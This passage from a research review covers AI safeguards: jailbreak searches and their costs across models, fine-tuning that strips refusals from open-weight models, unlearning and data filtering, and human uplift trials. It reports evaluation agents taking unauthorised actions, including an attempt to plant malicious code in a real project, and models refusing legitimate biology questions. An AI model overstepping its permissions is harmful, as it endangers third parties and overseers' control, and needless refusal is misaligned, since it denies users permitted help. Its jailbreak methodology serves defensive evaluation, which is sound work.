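FAR.AI assembled its jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, such as role-play settings, encodings and scripted follow-up messages, which can form more than 100 million combinations. A computer picked 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red teamer put together another 500 from blocks that tend to work, without tailoring them to any particular model.

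Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI used three stages. It tried each combination on eight requests per domain, then tried those that succeeded at least half the time on 24 more. Combinations that again succeeded at least half the time went on to all 72 requests, and those that reached the 75% threshold counted as universal jailbreaks for that domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
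|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Expert guidance raised the share of combinations that were universal jailbreaks from 6% to 77% for Grok and from 2% to 46% for Gemini. The expert used a small set of effective building blocks and mostly exploited the weak domains that the random search had exposed.

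Biology was again the exception. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in any of the four models, and the expert found none in Grok 4.5 either. When FAR.AI sent plain biological requests to Gemini, Google's service blocked at least 97% of them before the model produced any text, but it blocked none of the requests about cyberattacks, explosives or nuclear and radiological weapons. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every domain, which leaves out the exception for biology.

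Three automated graders had to agree before an answer counted as harmful. When checked against human labels on 600 answers, they wrongly flagged 2.3% of unsuccessful attempts and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. A technique that worked on 90% of requests would therefore score only about 69% and miss the threshold, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The graders looked for specific, relevant detail but did not check whether the instructions would work.

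### Where the $14,200 comes from

For Grok and Gemini, FAR.AI divided the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That calculation is impossible when a search finds none, so for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues instead calculated how common universal jailbreaks could be if a search had missed them all.

Suppose that a share *p* of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random combinations include none is

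(1 − *p*)^1000.

This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.003, or one in 334. If universal jailbreaks were more common than that, the search would probably have found at least one. At that rate, an attacker who tried combinations in random order would need about 334 on average to find one that worked. In FAR.AI's model, the attacker tries each combination on 8 requests and runs a full test on 103 only if at least half of the 8 succeed. Multiplying 334 by the cost of testing each combination gives the bound of $14,200.

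The bound applies to the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If universal jailbreaks were exactly as common as the calculation allows, an attacker would have about a 39% chance of finding one for half that cost. The bound is also $14,200 for biological weapons on Grok and Gemini, because the search found nothing there either. The figure depends on how long FAR.AI searched, so a longer search that found nothing would have produced a higher bound for the same safeguards.

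The two calculations also complicate FAR.AI's headline claim that costs varied more than a hundredfold. The ratio of $14,200 to $58 is about 245. The report's appendix applies the second method to all the models and estimates a cost of $102 to $206 for Grok in the four domains other than biology, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. By that method, the ranking stays the same and the gap is still large, with the strongest models costing at least 69 to 139 times as much to jailbreak as Grok and 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini.

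### The jailbreaks this search could not find

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI had found some in every round of testing. The results are compatible because the two groups tested under different conditions. AISI's testers could see the classifiers' outputs and adapt their attacks as they went. FAR.AI left out adaptive searches, which it calls dynamic attacks, because running them across so many requests would have been too expensive. It also could not see inside the safeguards and did not test the model as an agent.

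Timing may also explain part of the difference. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI reported before the launch. But AISI's expectation of finding similar jailbreaks suggests that the method mattered more.

FAR.AI does not treat its own result as proof of security. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, co-wrote an article published five days after the leaderboard, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). The article cites a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

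### A minimum standard

Timm and colleagues also propose a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques can reliably elicit usable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. The standard requires only protection that other developers already provide, so a company whose model fails has left out defences its competitors use, but a model could pass without being secure.

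FAR.AI recommends that developers meet the standard by monitoring a model's reasoning and internal signals, using independent input and output filters, and training the model to prioritise its developer's instructions over the user's. It also recommends testing combinations of jailbreaks. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

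A low bar of this kind is useful because Grok and Gemini failed against attacks that two competitors withstood, so their developers can't easily argue that the problem is unsolvable. But all 360 test requests were harmful, so FAR.AI did not measure false positives, which security professionals were complaining about in Fable 5. A standard for public purchasing would also need to limit false positives.

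FAR.AI has withheld some attacks and plans to revise the standard as new attacks appear, to make it harder for developers to train for the test.

Even if every hosted model met the standard, an attacker could turn to an open-weight one. In September 2026, Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming, tested six models of both kinds. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results on 1,849 human-written prompts, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for persuading a model to cooperate. The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave a prohibited answer to 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer did so for less than 16%, and the best two for less than 1%.

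An answer counted as prohibited if a language model judged it both offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. Each prompt was a single message, so these rates do not cover attackers who adapt or who spread a task over a conversation. The rates are also not directly comparable with FAR.AI's figures, because Scale measured how often individual prompts succeeded, while FAR.AI counted techniques that worked on most requests in a domain. A model could give prohibited answers to 15% of Scale's prompts without having a universal jailbreak, or have one and give few prohibited answers to those prompts.

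Oathout and colleagues share Bianco's objection to refusing basic security questions. For serious findings, they score what the user asked for separately from how far the answer would advance an attack. For example, the same working scanner for security flaws is a medium-level failure if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. Unlike FAR.AI's standard, they also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

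### The limits of testing before release

AISI depends on developers' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share a model, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but that had also been true of Mythos 5, which AISI did test.

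Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to temporarily withhold new models from AISI. It wanted to make sure that US systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that AISI would not test an Anthropic model. The US government reversed its position after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that developers may once again share models with AISI before release, but they still don't have to.

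AISI's findings on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI printed in its own system card, show little sign that AISI held back embarrassing results, though a tester who relies on a developer's goodwill might hesitate to publish them. Developers may still not fix the flaws that testers find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers listen to FAR.AI, which also tests models for many of them before release, but that they dispute how serious its findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

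Testing with the safeguards off carries its own risks. Ticong reports that AI agents given internet access in AISI's cyber tests took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations to tighten security, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. Such a pause can leave a new model untested when the results would be most useful.

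Even with full access, testers have little time. The private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 began on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI published the system card for its launch on 9 July. The safeguards may still be prototypes if testing starts early, but if it starts late, the developer has time to patch individual jailbreaks and not for a redesign like Anthropic's. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI's six-hour jailbreak, but AISI could not check how well the final version worked because the system it received had a configuration problem.

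Safeguards also keep changing after release. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 within weeks of its launch and loosened the filters in Fable 5.2, so evaluators who tested only the original system would learn little about how well the later ones resist attack. New versions are not always more secure. Expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3.

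FAR.AI plans to test each major new model after release, which would catch changes like these but not a developer adjusting a classifier's threshold between releases. OpenAI says it continues automated red teaming while a model is in use, but outsiders learn the results only if the company publishes them.

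## Experiments on models with public weights

A developer that learns of a new jailbreak can change its hosted service within days, but it can't change the copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded. Those copies also run without most of the safeguards covered so far, because whoever runs one can leave out the filters, and the developer can't monitor conversations or ban accounts.

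Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, and some open models have little of it even before anyone alters them. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to NIST, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks.

### Undoing refusals

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to teach a model the vocabulary of a trade, for example. Developers also use it to teach refusals, and the same process can reverse them. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2024 that this is easy because refusal training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. The model learns to open with an apology, but the training barely changes what it would otherwise have written next, so an attacker has little to undo.

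In 2023, Qi and colleagues had removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with a handful of examples, for less than a dollar. Zhan and colleagues did the same to GPT-4 with a small set of examples and reported a 95% success rate. Attempts to make open models resist such changes have generally failed within several hundred training steps, according to O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.)

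Only one person has to remove a model's refusals and share it, because anyone else can then download that version, just as they can reuse a published jailbreak. A safeguard in public weights therefore has to withstand the most skilled person willing to share a modified copy.

The experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so closed models are also vulnerable if their developers let customers train them. Because the customer never holds the weights, the developer can still inspect the training examples, test the altered model before the customer uses it, and keep its filters running. Halawi and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker could get past all three defences. They built a training set in which every example looked harmless on its own, and the resulting version of GPT-4 acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time.

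Newer filters that judge a request and its answer together may do better, although a probe that reads the main model's internal signals could lose accuracy once a customer has changed those signals. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, as Qi and colleagues found with ordinary, harmless training data. A developer that offers fine-tuning should therefore test each altered model as if it were new, even when it trusts the customer.

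### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Because refusals are easy to remove, researchers have tried to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. Unlearning methods attempt this after the main training. A typical one scrambles the model's internal signals on the unwanted subject, much as circuit breakers do. The model then scores badly on questions about that subject, but a bad score doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or just can't be retrieved in the usual way.

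In 2024, Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it. Playing an attacker who knows some of the supposedly forgotten facts, they fine-tuned the model on those facts, then asked it about others that could not be inferred from them. The training should not have helped if the knowledge was gone, but the model recovered 88% of its earlier accuracy. Łucki and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few examples unrelated to the forgotten subject could restore most of the hazardous knowledge that a leading unlearning method had suppressed.

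In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced the best-known version, called TAR, in 2024. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because two earlier teams had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. One of those teams, led by Qi, also found that apparent durability can depend on minor details of the test, such as the order of the attacker's examples.

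Circuit breakers were no more durable, and quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the protected models on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology.

### Erasing concepts from image models

Image models have the same problem. A model such as Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it in stages, guided by the words of the prompt. To erase a concept such as nudity or the style of a living artist, a developer trains the model further until naming the concept in a prompt no longer steers the image towards it. Gandikota and colleagues published an influential method for doing this in 2023.

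Later that year, Pham and colleagues tested seven erasure methods in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*. In every case, they recovered erased concepts by finding new inputs, without changing the model's weights. The models no longer connected a word with a kind of image but could still produce the image. In 2024, Suriyakumar and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on unrelated pictures could also bring back erased concepts, so a user might restore them unintentionally.

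The alternative is to train the model without the unwanted images. Stability AI removed sexually explicit pictures from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, but its filter was so strict that it also discarded many harmless pictures of people. The company loosened the filter within weeks.

### Filtering the training data of a language model

Filtering text involves the same trade-off on a much larger scale, since a language model's training data may include hundreds of millions of documents. *Deep Ignorance*, first published in August 2025, is the most thorough public test of such filtering for open-weight language models. It used a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge related to biological weapons.

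O'Brien and colleagues first had a language model list technical terms from about 24,000 biology papers. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in the training data. The rest could go to a small classifier, which judged what each document was about. It would keep a reminder to cover your cough so as not to spread pathogens, but remove an explanation of how to create one. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

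The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, identical except for the filtering. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. The weak filter did the same in that phase but used the classifier in a shorter final phase, where it removed 5.0% of documents, compared with 9.4% for the strong filter.

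To check whether filtering reduced general ability, the researchers tested the filtered and unfiltered models on common sense, text completion and academic subjects other than biology, and scored ordinary biology separately. They found no loss outside biology. However, the filter discards one document in twelve on the basis of a few words, so it will also remove some harmless material about biology.

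On questions about the filtered subject, the filtered models did no better than chance when they could not see a list of possible answers. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models with circuit breakers, so by that measure filtering protected less well than circuit breakers.

When the researchers tried to undo the filtering, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. Methods applied after training had withstood less than a tenth as much. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore any of the filtered knowledge.

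Ten thousand steps is still not many, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. In a later study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to recover the lost performance, and estimate that such a run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect finding suitable text to be harder. The proxy documents and their tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

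Filtering did not help when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer by reading a particular scientific abstract, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself, so filtering protects best against the use of information that is hard to find. Circuit breakers stopped the models from using the abstract, and combining them with filtering gave stronger protection than either method alone. But no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

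Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour, since a model can be rude or willing to help with a crime without knowing any particular fact. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text from training did not reliably make models harder to corrupt. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found something similar in the later training of Google's Gemini. Removing the examples that seemed to teach an unwanted behaviour often left the behaviour in place, because the model also picked it up from apparently unrelated examples written by an earlier model.

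A less sweeping filter may remove less knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. This reduced the model's advantage over random guessing on dangerous questions by a third and preserved its useful abilities.

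Another method is to train a model so that the dangerous knowledge collects in a small group of weights, which the developer deletes before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that this gives the developer two models from one training run. The developer can publish the model that lacks the knowledge and reserve the other for trusted users.

### Protein models without viruses

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of text. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, which helps in designing medicines but might also help someone design a dangerous virus. These models are small, and most developers publish the weights. Some developers leave viruses out of the training data as a precaution. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) says that developers have sometimes cited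 this filtering as a reason release is acceptable.

Early tests of filtering training data were discouraging. The DNA model Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) found that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases, and that a simple calculation on a model's internal signals could sometimes extract useful predictions without fine-tuning. Scale AI estimated that restoring Evo 2's ability with these viruses would take less than an hour on one H100, a common AI chip. However, the restored ability was too unreliable for practical misuse, and without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, it was hard to tell how much the filtering had removed.

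In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at AISI, reported training protein models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The broadest filter also removed closely related proteins found in other organisms.

Filtering made predictions about viral proteins worse but hardly changed predictions about other proteins, and the gap widened with model size. The researchers scored predictions with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a model ranks mutations exactly as laboratory experiments do and about 0 if its order is random. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it, or 36% as much (with a wide uncertainty range of 13% to 60%). On other proteins, the score rose equally with and without filtering. Most of the loss was in a single viral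 family, the retroviruses, and some other families showed almost none, so the average is a poor guide to the protection against a particular virus.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. The most expensive case, the largest model, took between 14 and 24 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ a second at its peak, and the researchers assumed that it would run at 34% of that speed. The upper figure then works out as

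24 × 10¹⁸ / (0.34 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 70,600 seconds,

or about 20 hours. At $4 an hour, that comes to roughly $80. Restoring only the ability to predict mutations took less than a third as many operations at most. The fine-tuning used no more than about 0.4% as many tokens as the original training.

The cost rose with the size of the model, which gives some hope for larger ones. But even if it kept rising in proportion, restoring a model a hundred times bigger would cost about $8,000. A shortage of data would not protect these models, as it might a language model, because the missing sequences came from a public database. The attacker still needs some skill in training models, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents could soon supply it.

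### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit hacking skills in a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. In October 2026, it announced that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports how the models did on Moonshot's test of their ability to exploit real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

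The first two figures measure the safeguard's effect. The released model scored 9.5 percentage points lower than the version without the removal and failed on twice as many tasks. The third figure shows that this effect was small compared with the model's general progress. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next, and the removal reduced that gain by about a sixth. Writing an exploit requires much the same skill as ordinary programming, so removing text about attacks probably can't reduce a model's hacking ability as much as removing data on viruses reduced its ability in virology.

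The figures can't show whether the reduction would survive fine-tuning, and there is reason to doubt it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) says that the model shares Kimi K3's base and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the removal left intact whatever Kimi K3 had learned about attacks in pre-training, and an attacker would be restoring a skill that Moonshot had declined to develop further.

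In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to vetted organisations in June, but five months later anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Whether to release the weights

Open-weight models have large benefits that hosted services cannot fully provide. A hospital can analyse patients' records without sending them to another company, and a laboratory can adapt a model to its own work. Researchers can also study safeguards directly. For example, O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models for others to attack.

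Public weights also give legitimate users an alternative when another model wrongly refuses to help. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher describes asking several models about a laboratory method for finding microbes in patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model answered, and a molecular biologist scored each answer at 85%, ten points higher than the answer from the older Claude Opus 5. This was a single question, but Hugging Face had a similar experience in July, when it needed an open model to investigate a break-in it had suffered.

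The best argument about misuse in favour of release is that a new model adds only what attackers can't already get. Moonshot reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7% of the exploit tasks, more than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so withholding Kimi would have denied attackers little. But this argument can justify a release only when another open model is already as capable, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open model to reach the level of Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

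The best argument against releasing weights is that release can't be undone. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June and put it back with another classifier, but a developer that discovers a serious danger in published weights can only warn people. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI, in its earlier assessment of Kimi K3, called this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

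Withholding weights mainly gives defenders time, as strong safeguards on hosted models do. AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in offensive cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Secrecy may also become less effective as agents improve. Some developers of biological AI tools release only partial information, and AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents can re-create published tools from limited information.

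Most models add little to what attackers already have, so the benefits of releasing them seem to outweigh this risk. But if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, none of the safeguards tested so far would justify publishing its weights, since an attacker with the right data might be able to undo the most durable one for less than $100.

A developer can run a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights and watch how people try to misuse it. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps from 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, which left less than two weeks to find and fix problems.

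## Trials of what people can do with a safeguarded model

A jailbreak rate measures how often a model gives harmful answers, but those answers do harm only when someone acts on them. To succeed, that person needs correct instructions and must be able to follow them, obtain the materials and notice when something goes wrong. Automated graders can check an answer's accuracy or detail, but they can't measure what a particular person could do with it, or how much of that they could have done with a search engine.

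### How an uplift trial works

Uplift trials directly measure what people can do with a safeguarded model. In the usual design, researchers recruit people roughly as skilled as the attackers they are worried about. They randomly assign some to use a model and the internet, and the rest, the control group, to use only the internet. Both groups get the same task and amount of time. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more persistent than those who don't.

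As in government testing, a trial with the safeguards removed measures only capability. A trial with the safeguards on measures how much help a member of the public could get from the model, taking into account any delay from refusals. Measuring how much the safeguards protect requires both trials, because the protection is the difference between their results.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. This makes safeguards harder to test, because a filter may correctly let a harmless task through.

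### Biology tasks on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, mostly from the arts and social sciences, answered written questions, alternating between access to models and access to only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and were randomly assigned to one condition for longer coding tasks. The longest task allowed 13 hours. Participants could use several models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with safeguards on.

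Access to models increased accuracy about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a large effect. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

Novices with models did better than experts without them on three of the four sets of questions that had an expert score. On virology troubleshooting, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The comparison favours the novices, who had up to an hour and a half per question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. Models alone often did better than novices with models. On molecular biology questions, a model alone scored 49.2%, and novices with models scored 25.3%.

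The models gave no advantage on one long virology task, where novices with models scored 53.4% and the control group scored 58.2%. Both groups had received the main scientific paper on the method, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed the need to search the literature. If so, much of a model's value to a novice comes from finding and explaining the right source.

AISI found a similar effect when it asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high with a model as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

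### Whether the safeguards hindered anyone

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. The evidence for this is weak. A language model searched participants' free-text notes for complaints about refusals, and nobody asked them about safeguards directly, so anyone who met a refusal but did not mention it counted as having no difficulty.

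The same method found mentions of refusals for 25% of participants with models and 22% of those in the control condition. The control participants had no model that could refuse them, so at least some of the labels must be wrong or refer to something else. Many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory problems that a safeguard might reasonably allow.

When the researchers gave the long virology task directly to four models, safeguards led two of them to refuse most or all of the prompts. A participant who met such a refusal could try another model.

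The safeguards did not prevent a large improvement on these tasks, but the trial can't show how much larger the improvement would have been without them. Zhang and colleagues also argue that misleading answers may deter attackers better than refusals, because refusals prompt people to look elsewhere. They did not compare the two experimentally, and false answers would also mislead honest users the model mistook for attackers.

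### Biology in a laboratory

Good answers from a model helped much less when people had to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, in a Massachusetts laboratory. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless. Participants received safety training but no other instruction in laboratory work, and had to choose their own methods and materials.

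The 77 people in the model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore says little about how well safeguards protect. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks:

| Group | Completed the core tasks | Grew cells successfully |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models and internet | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 68.8% |
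| Internet only | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Few people finished the core tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, which means the models might have reduced success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the low rate they observed in the control group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

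Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The model group grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers decided to pool all the tasks in one analysis. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

By then, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices in the laboratory could not make full use of what the models knew. Models often gave them wrong genetic sequences or materials, errors that novices would have struggled to notice. The novices with access to models requested their first materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to request the right ones.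 Four in ten of them never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

A large uplift in the laboratory would not raise the danger to the public by the same amount, because an attack has other stages. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

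### Developers' own trials

Developers mostly run uplift trials to judge how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with such a trial. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with Claude used a version without safeguards.

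Anthropic again removed the safeguards for the trials in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that preceded Mythos 5. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write instructions for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet.

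None of their protocols was complete, and even the best had two critical failures, so a better average score doesn't mean that anyone could have made the virus. But it may be an early warning, since a newer model might remove the remaining errors.

In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. Expert graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Such findings strongly influence decisions about release. In an outside review of the later Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that Anthropic based most of its judgment about the model's chemical and biological risk on weaknesses the model showed in red-teaming exercises with people.

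Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. That baseline works for studying how far AI has advanced, but an attacker today can also use open-weight models.

### Hacking

The best evidence from these trials that safeguards slow people down is in cybersecurity. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, randomly gave half of 157 participants access to 2025 AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants tried to complete three simulated attacks from start to finish. RAND, a research organisation commissioned by AISI, ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026.

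Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-up messages. Aguirre and colleagues say this reduced their efficiency. Because nobody used the same models without safeguards, the trial can't show whether the refusals stopped anyone from completing an attack.

AI's effect on completion rates was mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

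Newer models soon surpassed these results. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and a person did little except deal with stalled processes. The models' safeguards evidently did not prevent this, but the challenges were practice exercises, and a model may be more willing to help with those than with an attack on a real company.

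The simulated systems also had no defenders watching them, so success in an exercise does not mean that a real attack would cause damage. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that a risk assessment must also consider whether attackers would adopt the tool and what harm they could do with it.

### Why the results differ

The two biology trials found effects of different sizes mainly because they set different tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. Scoring widened the gap further, since Zhang and colleagues gave credit for individual questions while Hong and colleagues required success on three difficult tasks. Skill and model generation explain little of the gap, because both trials studied novices using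 models from around mid-2025. Safeguards can't explain it either, because the laboratory trial found the smaller effect even with the classifiers switched off.

In cybersecurity, the model generation seems to matter most. The 2025 chatbots advised people who then carried out the attack, whereas the 2026 agents carried it out themselves. Biology still involves manual work that a language model can't do alone, so uplift there may rise more slowly. But the laboratory trial is more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that newer models could do.

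The evidence is mixed on whether less or more skilled people gain more from AI. In the RAND trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants, though the difference was uncertain. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that in a hacking contest with 1,078 teams, experienced teams gained a lot from AI agents while less skilled ones did worse. The contest did not assign AI at random, so the RAND trial is better evidence. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field.

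### A trial of the safeguard itself

None of these trials randomised the safeguard. A trial that did would need at least three groups, with one using only the internet, one using a model with its normal safeguards and one using the same model without them. If *I*, *S* and *U* are their success rates, the share of the uplift that the safeguards remove is

(*U* − *S*) / (*U* − *I*).

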